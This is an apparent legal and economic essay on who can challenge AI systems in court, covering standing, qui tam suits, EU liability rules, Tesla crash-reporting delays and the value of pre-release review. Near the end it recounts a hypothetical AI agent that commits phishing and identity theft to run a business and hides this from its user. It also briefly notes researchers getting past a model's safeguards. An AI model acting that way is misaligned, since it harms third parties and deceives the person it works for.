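A developer whose application the authority refused would have standing almost automatically, since the decision would block its product. Courts would therefore hear more complaints that the authority was too strict than that it was too lenient. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a tendency for officials to refuse too much because they fear blame. Developers' challenges might offset this tendency, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance.

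There may be no one with standing to sue if the danger is spread over the whole population and has not yet caused harm. Suppose a developer releases a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Everyone is at some risk, but no one can show that an attack is imminent or that it will hurt them in particular. The harm also depends on what a terrorist decides to do, and courts are reluctant to speculate about the choices of people who are not parties to the case. Survivors could sue, but only after an attack.

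Supporters of the mifepristone plaintiffs had suggested that somebody must be able to sue. The Supreme Court rejected this "if not us, who?" argument and said that some issues may be left to politics. If Congress wants someone to act against an AI model before it is used in an attack, it will probably have to give the job to officials.

### Borrowed injuries and agency hearings

A relator in a qui tam suit can have standing based on the government's injury. In the Supreme Court's *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of exaggerating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. The Court held that his hope of a reward did not give him standing, since someone who has bet on a lawsuit also stands to gain from the result but has no standing. But the False Claims Act had assigned him part of the government's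 claim for damages, and courts let people sue on claims assigned to them. He still lost, because the Act does not let relators sue states. A relator therefore could not use it against a state agency that misled the federal government about an AI system.

The same reasoning might not cover a new law that rewarded people for exposing false safety statements made to consumers, because the government would have no damages claim to assign. The law's defenders could point to English and early American statutes that paid informers a share of fines even when the informer had suffered no injury. It would be legally safer for Congress to give relators a share of a penalty owed to the government than to give each citizen a separate right to $100.

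Congress can let agencies, unlike courts, hear challenges from people with no stake in the outcome. The Supreme Court confirmed this for inter partes review of patents in *Cuozzo Speed Techs. LLC v. Lee* (2016). But such challengers face a difficulty if they lose and want to appeal.

Consumer Watchdog, a charity, asked the patent office in 2006 to re-examine a patent on human embryonic stem cells, which it thought burdened publicly funded research in California. The office upheld the patent. The statute said the charity could appeal, but Judge Rader (2014) wrote in *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* that it could not, because it did no stem cell research and had only a "general grievance". An owner who loses a patent can appeal because it has lost something of value.

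Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Finds Consumer Watchdog Lacks Standing to Appeal Reexamination Decision* warns that the ruling may discourage some challengers from starting a case. If only the developer can appeal, an official who wants to avoid being overruled also has a reason to favour the developer. An AI authority could reduce this problem with an internal appeal board, which could hear appeals from both sides without meeting the requirements of Article III.

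### Approved bodies in the EU

The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets organisations approved by member states, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of consumers. These "qualified entities" can ask a court to stop a company from breaking any law the directive lists. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list.

An entity seeking an injunction does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was negligent, only that the breach may harm consumers' collective interests. A European association could therefore act on the kind of risk that was not enough to let the 6,332 people in TransUnion's files sue for damages. It can also seek compensation if it shows that consumers suffered a loss, though countries differ on whether consumers must first sign up to the case.

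The association can still sue only over a breach of the law, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The directive also protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it may not help a job applicant rejected by a ranking program. Suing is also a financial risk, because the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs.

### When a challenge pays

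A person who cares only about money will bring a challenge if *p* × *G* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what the challenger personally gains by winning, and *C* is the cost. Suppose an AI system wrongly costs each of a million people $20, and a challenge has a 40% chance of success and costs $500,000. The total loss is $20 million, so the challenge is worth $8 million to the victims as a group, 16 times its cost. But a victim who sues alone can expect to gain only 0.4 × $20 = $8, so none has a financial reason to do so, even though all of them have standing.

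If the $20 million had instead been the government's money, a relator could sue for three times the loss, or $60 million. A 20% share would be $12 million, and a 40% chance of winning it is worth $4.8 million. The reward is large enough to attract weak cases too, since this relator would break even with only about a 4% chance of winning. The calculation leaves out the defendant's legal costs.

A class action, in which one lawyer sues for all the victims together, can also make the case worth bringing. A lawyer who would receive a quarter of the $20 million expects $2 million. However, many consumer contracts require customers to bring their claims individually before a private arbitrator. American courts usually enforce these terms, which leaves the victim with an expected $8 again.

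A single serious injury can justify a lawsuit. If a family has a 40 percent chance of winning $5 million over a death, and its lawyer would take a third, the lawyer can expect about $667,000 on average. This helps explain why the best-known suits against chatbot developers concern deaths and serious illness, even though smaller harms may be far more common.

### The likely challengers

| Challenger | What they know | What they may gain | What they risk |
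|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Their own conversations and losses | Compensation | Legal costs and loss of privacy |
| Rivals | How similar systems fail | Customers, or a delay for a competitor | Retaliation, or a ruling that also applies to them |
| Employees | Internal tests and decisions | A reward, if public money is involved | Their jobs and the value of their shares |
| Campaign groups | The law, and complaints from many people | A change in policy, publicity and donations | Staff time and legal costs |
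| Insurers | Patterns across thousands of claims | Money they have paid out | Business with AI companies |
| State attorneys general | Complaints, and documents they can demand | Penalties and credit with voters | Their budgets, and defeat in court |

Employees often have the best evidence and the most to lose. Many also own shares in their employer, so a successful challenge could cost them money even if nobody retaliated.

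Rivals have the skill to find faults that ordinary users would miss. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. But developers' systems often share weaknesses, so a company that proved a competitor's chatbot unsafe for epileptic patients might have to withdraw its own. Some rivals are also business partners. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money if its models left the market.

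Campaign groups can act on dangers even when a challenge would earn no money, because they value a change in policy for its own sake. But they depend on donors and publicity, so they may focus on famous companies and overlook an obscure program that ranks job applicants. In American courts, they often need to find an injured person who is willing to sue.

Insurers may be the most underrated challengers. An insurer that pays for a customer's loss can usually take over the customer's claim against whoever caused it. In Stevens's case, the Supreme Court cited such suits as ones that courts routinely hear. Suppose a health insurer has paid $3,000 for each of 2,000 emergency visits that followed bad advice from a chatbot. No patient would sue over $3,000, but the insurer has a $6 million claim, worth $2.4 million at a 40% chance of winning. The pattern is hard to find, since a hospital bill might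 record a seizure but not the chatbot conversation before it. Insurers that also sell liability cover to AI companies may prefer raising premiums to suing.

State attorneys general can usually sue under consumer protection law without showing that their state has lost money. McCubbins thought politicians respond to complaints because they earn political credit for it, and most attorneys general can earn that credit too because they are elected. Pennsylvania's case against Character.ai shows that a state can also look for harm before a victim sues. States may have standing against federal agencies where private groups would not. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the state could sue partly because rising seas threatened land it owned. But attorneys general have limited staff, and the proposed Senate bill would override some of the state laws they might enforce.

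### Free riding, buy-offs and obstruction

If one person's challenge forces a developer to correct its system, everyone who uses the system benefits. In the example of the million victims, 50 cents from each would pay for the case. But each victim does better by letting the others pay, so they may never raise the money. Rivals have the same problem, because a company that gets a bad approval cancelled also helps all the other competitors, who pay nothing.

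A developer may also pay a challenger not to pursue a case. The relator in the example expects $4.8 million, while the company expects to lose 40% of $60 million, or $24 million. A secret payment of $10 million would leave both better off, at the public's expense. The False Claims Act guards against this by requiring the court and the attorney general to consent before a relator can drop a suit. The patent office may continue a review after the challenger has settled, as the Supreme Court noted in Cuozzo's case. In the EU, a court must check any settlement over compensation for consumers. These safeguards apply only after someone has filed a case, so a developer can still try to buy a challenger's silence before then.

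Some challengers benefit from a challenge even if they lose, as drug companies could when their petitions delayed generic rivals. This motive is weaker when the product stays in use during the challenge. An authority that can suspend a disputed AI system should therefore require evidence of serious danger before doing so, or rivals will file challenges to get systems suspended. The EU directive also bars companies from funding compensation claims against their competitors.

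Rewards for suing have long attracted opportunists. As the US Supreme Court recounts, English informers used obsolete laws to harass people, so Parliament passed laws in 1576 and 1589 that penalised vexatious informers and limited where and when they could sue. Parliament abolished the last informer suits in 1951. This history suggests that a scheme rewarding people for suing over AI systems would need penalties for abusive suits from the start.

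### Harms that nobody is likely to challenge

Small losses are likely to go unchallenged if customers have signed away their right to join class actions and no public money is involved. An attorney general could act, but might not hear about the losses, because few people complain to the state about losing $20.

Hidden harms are even harder to challenge. If a program marks down a job applicant for age, the applicant has standing but does not know it. The employer may not know about the bias either, and competitors whose programs share it have no reason to raise it. Unless an employee speaks up or an official tests the program, it could keep rejecting older applicants for years.

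Some damage affects things that people share. If AI-written comments swamp an agency's public consultations, officials may stop reading them carefully, and everyone loses a little influence. No individual could easily show how a decision would have differed without the comments, and whoever sent them may be impossible to trace.

The most serious gap is that few people have both the ability and a reason to challenge an AI system before it causes a catastrophe. Potential victims cannot yet sue, insurers have paid no claims, a rival may be building a model with the same dangerous abilities, and an employee who reports the danger can seldom expect a reward.

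## What a challenger must prove, and where the evidence comes from

People who have standing and a reason to act can still lose because they cannot prove their case. The developer bears the burden of proof before approval. After release, the burden usually passes to the challenger, even though the developer still holds the test results. Mondaq's *Defective by design*, an article on European liability law, points out that this imbalance has long held back claims over sophisticated technology.

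### The burdens compared

| Procedure | Who must prove the case | What they must show | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer | The system meets the authority's safety standard | As the authority requires |
| US inter partes review | The challenger | The invention was not new, or was obvious | More likely than not |
| US patent trial | Whoever disputes the patent | The patent is invalid | Clear and convincing evidence |
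| Qui tam suit | The relator or the government | A knowingly false claim that mattered to the payment | More likely than not, with details of the fraud in the complaint |
| Vehicle recall order | NHTSA | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | More likely than not, if the maker goes to court |
| EU AI Act measures | The European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must also have raised "serious and substantiated concern" | The Act sets no general standard |

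"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. Courts attach no number to the stricter standard, "clear and convincing", but lawyers often put it at around 75%. If an old product manual makes it 60% likely that an invention was not new, the patent office should cancel the patent, but a court should uphold it.

In *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011), the Supreme Court confirmed the stricter standard for trials. Microsoft argued that i4i's patent was invalid because i4i had sold the invention more than a year before applying for the patent. The source code of the earlier product no longer existed, so both sides relied on testimony about what the product did. Microsoft wanted the lower standard because the examiner had never considered this product. The Court refused, but said that a jury may give more weight to evidence the examiner had not seen.

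Approval could shield an AI system from challenge in the same way. If courts presumed that an approved chatbot was safe, neurologists would need unusually strong evidence to prove a danger that the authority had never examined. A law could avoid this by limiting the presumption to what the authority tested.

A relator faces the lower standard at trial but a strict requirement when filing the complaint. Federal rules require anyone alleging fraud to describe it "with particularity", which means saying who lied, about what, when, where and how. This stops people from suing first and looking for fraud later, but it also means the relator needs these details before a court will make the company hand over documents. The engineer who saw both error rates could supply them, but an outsider who had only tested the chatbot might not be able to. Courts also disagree on whether the complaint must identify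 an actual false invoice.

The relator must then prove what the company knew. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that this depends on what the company believed when it asked for payment, so its lawyers cannot defend it later by finding an innocent reading of the contract. A vendor that reported a 0.8% error rate without running any tests would probably count as reckless, which is enough, but one that ran a poor test in good faith probably would not.

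The standard for vehicle recalls may suit AI best. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in ordinary use, including foreseeable misuse. The government didn't have to identify the engineering cause. By that reasoning, a regulator could act against a chatbot that often gave dangerous advice even if nobody could explain why.

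The AI Act reverses the burden of proof on one point. It presumes that models trained with the most computing power pose systemic risks, and a provider that contests this for its own model must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception. The Commission must still justify any measure it requests, but its right to examine models gives it evidence that a private challenger would lack.

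### Why faults in AI are hard to prove

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it gives dangerous dosage advice once in every 200 conversations. An expert who asks the question 100 times has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the dangerous answer. The developer could truthfully tell a court that an independent expert had failed to reproduce the fault. A saved transcript proves that the chatbot gave the advice once, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether a safer design was possible.

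The version of the system that gave the advice may also no longer be available. The developer may have kept the model but changed the instructions, filters or search tools around it.

Several companies may share responsibility. In a hospital, one firm may have trained the model, another built a triage assistant on it, and a third connected the assistant to patients' records. If the assistant overlooks a drug interaction, each firm can blame the others, and the patient may have to obtain evidence from all three.

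Statistics can show that a system harms people without showing whom it harmed. Suppose 100,000 people with epilepsy use the same chatbot, and 650 of them go to hospital with a seizure in a given year, when 500 would have gone without it. If the chatbot explains the whole difference, it caused 150 of the 650 admissions, so the probability that it caused any particular one is 150 ÷ 650, or 23%. If each patient must show a probability above 50% and has no other evidence, all 650 would lose in court, including the 150 whom the chatbot harmed.

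If there had been 1,100 admissions, the probability would be 600 ÷ 1,100, or 55%. All 1,100 patients could then win, including the 500 who would have gone to hospital anyway. In general, if users face *R* times the normal risk, the probability is (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*. This exceeds 50% only when the chatbot more than doubles the risk.

Real data would be harder to interpret. People who ask a chatbot about their pills may already be having trouble with them, so part of the excess could have another cause. The chatbot may also have kept some users out of hospital, in which case it harmed more than 150.

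Individual evidence can overcome the problem. If a transcript shows that the chatbot told a patient to halve her dose a week before her seizure, the probability in her case is far higher than 23%. A regulator doesn't need to know which patients the chatbot harmed, because 150 extra admissions are a good reason to correct it.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for injured people to prove their case. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. It is less clear which rules apply to a chatbot launched in 2025 and heavily updated in 2027. The directive restarts its ten-year limit on claims after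 a "substantial modification", so a claimant could argue that a major update should also bring the chatbot under the new rules.

Suppose a French woman with epilepsy uses a chatbot first released in 2027, cuts her dose on its advice and dies of a seizure. Her family sues the developer.

The family first has to show that the chatbot is a product. The directive's definition includes software, and a commercial service counts even if users pay nothing. Only free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. But under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The developer would probably cite a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was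 not a defective product. The family could reply that the newspaper merely printed a columnist's words, while the chatbot's software produced the advice itself and fitted it to her questions. This seems the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

The family must also show that the chatbot was defective, meaning less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, so a notice saying "not for medical advice" would not be decisive if the developer knew that patients asked about their drugs. Courts must also consider any recall, which means a regulator's action against the chatbot could later help the family. A newer and better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

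The family can then ask the court for evidence from the developer. If the transcript and medical records make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of dosage questions. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the developer present the material in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence consisted of millions of log entries. The developer can ask for evidence too, including the woman's other conversations. American courts already allow extensive disclosure before trial, but many European courts do not, so this right matters more in Europe.

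The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The safety rules include those in the AI Act, as the legal publisher Chambers notes. Breaches of the AI Act may not help many claimants at first, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 and a general chatbot may not be high-risk. Once the family has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the death if such a defect typically causes this kind of harm.

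If the family still faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the family has shown to be likely. According to the preamble, the family need not explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The presumption should help a great deal in countries where judges normally expect to be fully convinced, such as Germany, but may add little where "more likely than not" is already enough. A patient whose only evidence is the 23% figure would probably lose in any country.

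### How a developer can answer

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. It might use its logs to show that the woman had decided to cut her dose before she asked, or that the chatbot warned her to see a doctor first. It might also offer medical evidence that an infection or another drug caused the seizure. The court can reduce the compensation if she was partly at fault, but not because someone else, such as her clinic, also contributed.

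Makers of ordinary goods can escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. A software developer cannot use this defence for faults in updates it controls, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. AI developers will probably use this second defence often, because they keep discovering new things about their models after release. But the defence fails if the knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect, even if the developer did not have that knowledge, and countries may abolish the defence for certain products.

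While the EU was negotiating the directive, industry groups objected that the presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. A developer that cannot fully explain its own model could struggle to show that the model did not cause a death. This difficulty is real, but the family faces it too, without the developer's data or engineers, and must first show that its account is likely.

Companies also worried that rivals or litigation funders would use weak claims to obtain trade secrets. Courts can limit who sees this material, but claimants can easily show that a claim is plausible, so the risk will depend largely on how strictly judges apply the proportionality test. Another objection is that the cost of claims and insurance could delay AI systems that are safer than what they would replace. Nobody yet knows how large this effect will be. The Commission must report on costs, benefits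 and the availability of insurance by 9 December 2030.

The directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so a job applicant whom a program rejected because of age cannot use it. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination, but according to Chambers, the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

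### Laws that create evidence

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence only if it already exists. Some newer laws require developers to keep written records before anyone sues, so challengers do not have to depend on employees willing to risk their jobs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

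Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against its published framework. If a developer promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then released one untested, a journalist or employee could point to the broken promise. But in California only the attorney general can sue over it, seeking a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state's public records law does not cover their incident reports. Illinois's audits could show whether a company follows its framework, although an auditor paid by the company has some reason to be lenient.

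None of these laws would help the French family, even if they lived in California. The laws concern catastrophes and a few other grave events, such as a developer losing control of a model. A chatbot that gave thousands of epilepsy patients bad advice could cause great harm without triggering a report.

American rules on crashes are broader. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Carmakers now have five days to report severe crashes and about a month to report less serious ones, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver assistance systems*.

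In October 2024, four of these reports led NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced system than Autopilot, can cope with glare, fog and dust. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. The agency then began an engineering analysis.

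The public learns much less than NHTSA does. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far, and blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of them as confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. Lambert identifies the crashes by comparing the remaining details, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news stories. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths that an investigation had traced.

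Tesla's cars probably drive more miles with such systems on than any other company's, so Tesla's large share of the reports does not show that its cars are more dangerous. NHTSA does not require companies to report those miles, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to require mileage figures and asked why it let Tesla withhold so much. The agency has described the reports as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, which is a sensible use if the reports arrive early enough.

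### Tesla's late crash reports

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter dated 10 October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain each late report and list every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected its reporting. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which its staff had read about in a newspaper. Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, and up to about $139 million for a related series of failures.

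NHTSA's October letter was milder than the version dated 25 September, which listed about 120 late reports. In September, staff told Tesla to list every reportable crash that it had learned of from customers' claims and had not reported. In October, they instead asked how Tesla handled such claims and whether any of its data might still be incomplete. The October request relies more on Tesla's description of its own procedures and is a less direct test of its records than the September request would have been.

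Late reports can delay repairs as well as investigations. The fatal crash in the visibility investigation happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. By Tesla's analysis, that update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the update, and NHTSA has not said when Tesla learned of the crash. NHTSA also thinks that limits in Tesla's data labelling could have led the company to underreport crashes of this kind. When the agency described its findings in March 2026, it still did not know which cars had the update.

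Tesla sent its first response to the audit on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret (Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). In the visibility investigation, Tesla had asked for secrecy for an entire answer, so NHTSA could not give the public any version of it (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced no finding or penalty in the audit, which appears to still be open after more than 15 months.

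A reporting duty fails if the company doesn't notice the incident, and the worst crashes may be the easiest to miss. Tesla learns of many crashes from data its cars transmit, and the senators warn that a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends it. Regulators could find some of the missing cases by comparing companies' reports with police and hospital records. They could also copy the European rule on undisclosed evidence. If a company failed to report a crash on time, the regulator would presume its software was at fault until the company showed otherwise, so withholding a report would no longer help its defence.

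## When correcting later is good enough: cost, liability and speed

A company that expects to pay for every injury it causes has a reason to prevent injuries, even if no official examines its product first. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared this incentive with safety rules that apply before an accident. He argued that the better choice depends on whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. He therefore thought it made sense to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious dangers to health and the environment directly.

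### Shavell's conditions applied to AI developers

Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials, because each company can choose its own precautions, while a less informed official may demand the wrong ones. AI developers usually know more because they have the test results and users' conversations. But governments know more about some threats, such as which weaknesses in military networks a hostile state could exploit. An authority can also collect incident reports from many developers, while each developer sees mostly its own incidents.

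The second condition, ability to pay, depends on the size of the harm. A large AI company could easily pay $5 million to a bereaved family. But suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $50 million a year on removing the risk, although spending up to 20 times as much would be worthwhile for the public. Economists such as Shavell call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, if insurers were willing to cover such losses.

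A company may also avoid being sued. If victims sue over only one in ten of the injuries a chatbot causes, the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm, so liability gives it only a tenth of the incentive to prevent it. Courts could in theory multiply the damages by ten, but they seldom know how many victims did not sue.

Even victims who sue may be unable to prove what caused their injury. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that courts already deal with similar uncertainty in medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Some American courts compensate such patients for a lost chance of recovery. Courts could do the same for the chatbot that caused 150 of 650 seizures. Each of the 650 patients would receive 23% of their losses, so the developer would pay for the equivalent of 150 seizures, the number its chatbot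 caused. Malpractice patients know who treated them, but this approach would not help people who never suspect the software, such as most rejected job applicants.

Liability is cheaper to run than approval when there are many developers and few accidents. Courts do nothing until somebody suffers harm, whereas an approval authority has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. The saving is large for hiring and credit software, which has many small sellers, but much smaller for the most capable general-purpose models.

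A large accident could make correcting later the worse option. If one faulty model harmed people in all 50 American states, its developer might face thousands of suits under different state laws, with different juries deciding what counts as "reasonable care". *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* adds that when courts make errors, unpredictable suits discourage companies from entering a market. Safety standards could then encourage useful products if companies that met them faced smaller penalties or none.

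Whether liability is enough therefore depends on the harm. It works fairly well for a death after bad medical advice if the family finds the transcript, since the developer can pay and the family knows whom to sue. It works poorly when a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, because the damage could be many times what the developer could pay, and governments may understand the threat better than the developer does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk to the right level by itself, and Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson later examined when to use both.

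### Liability without agreement about the risk

Some researchers think advanced AI could soon threaten human survival, while others think such fears are greatly exaggerated. An approval authority has to take a position on this before deciding which models to allow. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability avoids this problem. He expects rules made amid such disagreement to be too lax or too strict. Under liability, a company that believes its product is safe can release it, and pays damages if it is wrong. The company also has a reason to keep looking for dangers after release, whereas a company that has approval may have little reason to do more than its permit requires.

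Weil's argument depends on strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The usual American rule for accidents is negligence, which asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and courts apply it narrowly. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether a lighter car would have been enough for the trip. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer used standard safety techniques but not whether it should have built a system with those abilities at all.

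Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The victims cannot blame the user, who had no way of knowing. To win against the developer, they would have to prove that a particular precaution would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would make the developer liable if a human who did the same thing would be liable and neither the user nor any company that had modified the system could reasonably have foreseen the agent's conduct.

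The example also shows why market pressure is not enough. A user who gets bad answers can switch to another chatbot, but people whose identities an agent steals were never the developer's customers, so they cannot put pressure on the developer by leaving.

Critics can reply that some harms are too large to compensate. Damages can't compensate people who have died, and a bankrupt developer can't pay the survivors in full. Weil has proposed elsewhere that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where something much worse could easily have happened. This would make companies pay for part of the catastrophic risk in advance, but only if a smaller accident came first and somebody sued over it.

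Liability also leaves each company to act on its own estimate of the danger. If a developer thinks its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true chance is one in 1,000, it will give the prospect of damages a thousandth of the weight it should. The most optimistic developer would therefore take the fewest precautions. Weil says that courts do not need to agree on the risk beforehand, but under liability the company that profits from the release still has to judge it.

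Liability has a practical advantage in the United States because it already exists. According to an article in Lawfare, a regulatory regime for the most capable models would probably need an act of Congress, while injured people can sue today.

### What speed is worth

Shavell's four conditions do not include speed. He asks how careful a company will be before an accident, and it matters little to that question whether a court takes one year or five, as long as the company eventually pays. But a faulty AI system can keep harming new people until somebody corrects it, and the number harmed can rise quickly as more people use it.

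Suppose that a faulty system causes *h* dollars of harm a day at release, and that daily harm doubles every *d* days. Let *T* be the response time, meaning the number of days from release until somebody has detected the fault, decided to act and repaired the system. Adding up the harm over that time gives:

total harm = h × d / ln 2 × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. A review before release is worth its delay when:

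chance of a defect × chance that the review catches it × total harm > cost of waiting

In this invented example, a system has a 10% chance of a defect. Harm from the defect would start at $100,000 a day and double every 30 days, and the response would take 300 days. A 30-day review would catch half of all defects, but waiting for it would cost $5 million a day in lost profits and lost benefits to users, or $150 million in total.

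A defect would cause about $4.4 billion of harm. The review has a 5% chance of preventing it (10% × 50%), so it saves an expected $221 million or so, more than it costs. If daily harm stayed at $0.1 million, a defect would cause $30 million of harm, and the review would save an expected $1.5 million.

| Assumption | Harm from a defect | Expected saving from review | Worth $150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
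| Harm doubles every 30 days | $4.4 billion | $221 million | Yes |
| Harm doubles every 60 days | $268 million | $13 million | No |
| Harm doubles every 30 days, then levels off after day 150 | $614 million | $31 million | No |
| Harm doubles every 30 days, but the response takes 150 days | $134 million | $7 million | No |
| Harm stays constant | $30 million | $1.5 million | No |

The result depends heavily on the rate of growth, which nobody knows before release. Real growth also slows as a product runs out of new users. A regulator could use the formula to sort products by how much caution they deserve, but not to calculate a precise answer. A feature that a company switches on for hundreds of millions of people at once deserves more caution than a program it sells to one hospital at a time.

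With the original numbers, the review breaks even at a response time of about 283 days. If authorities and companies can reliably correct faults faster than that, the review costs more than it saves. Cutting the response time from 300 days to 270 would halve the harm, so it would save as much in expectation as a review that catches half of all defects. If better monitoring could achieve this for less than $150 million, it would be a better purchase than the review.

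The calculation leaves out harmless systems that reviewers wrongly refuse. Suppose reviewers refuse 5% of harmless systems, and each refusal keeps a useful product off the market for 300 days at a cost of $5 million a day. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × $1.5 billion, or about $68 million. That would offset nearly all of the $71 million gain from review in the original example.

The formula also leaves out irreversible harm, which favours review before release. It assumes that money can measure the damage and that the damage stops once somebody repairs the system. Neither assumption holds for a death, and copies of an open-weight model can go on causing harm after the developer has fixed the original. The formula also does not suit a danger that does no harm for months and then causes a single catastrophe, because a fast response afterwards would save few people.

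### How long corrections take

Official deadlines are a poor guide to response times, because many procedures have none and authorities often miss those that exist. The same is true of the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. It accepted the company's corrective measures only on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces provisional findings about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, in a case that began in April 2024. These delays now matter for chatbots too, because the Commission added ChatGPT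 to its list of the largest services in August (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

| Procedure | Official deadline | Observed time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own rollback of GPT-4o | None | About four days |
| Waymo's own fix for school buses | None | Eight weeks from the first known incident |
| Vehicle-defect petition | 120 days | 240 days in one case, three years in another, both ending in refusal |
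| Complaint to the FTC about OpenAI | None | 15 weeks and 23 months until news of an investigation |
| US inter partes review | Usually one year from opening | About 18 months from filing |
| European patent opposition | None in law | 19.1 months on average in standard cases, before any appeal |
| Recall of Tesla's Autopilot | None in law | 28 months from the start of the investigation |
| Digital Services Act case | None | X: 24 months to a fine. Meta: about 31 months to provisional findings |
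| Qui tam suit over vaccine data | 60 days for the government's first look, often longer | Nearly six years until an appeals court upheld the dismissal |
| Recall of a model under the AI Act | None | Not yet used |

Most of these times start with a complaint or an investigation rather than at release, so they understate the response time. Tesla's recall, for example, came almost six years after the first crash on NHTSA's list. Several rows also end with a decision that corrected nothing.

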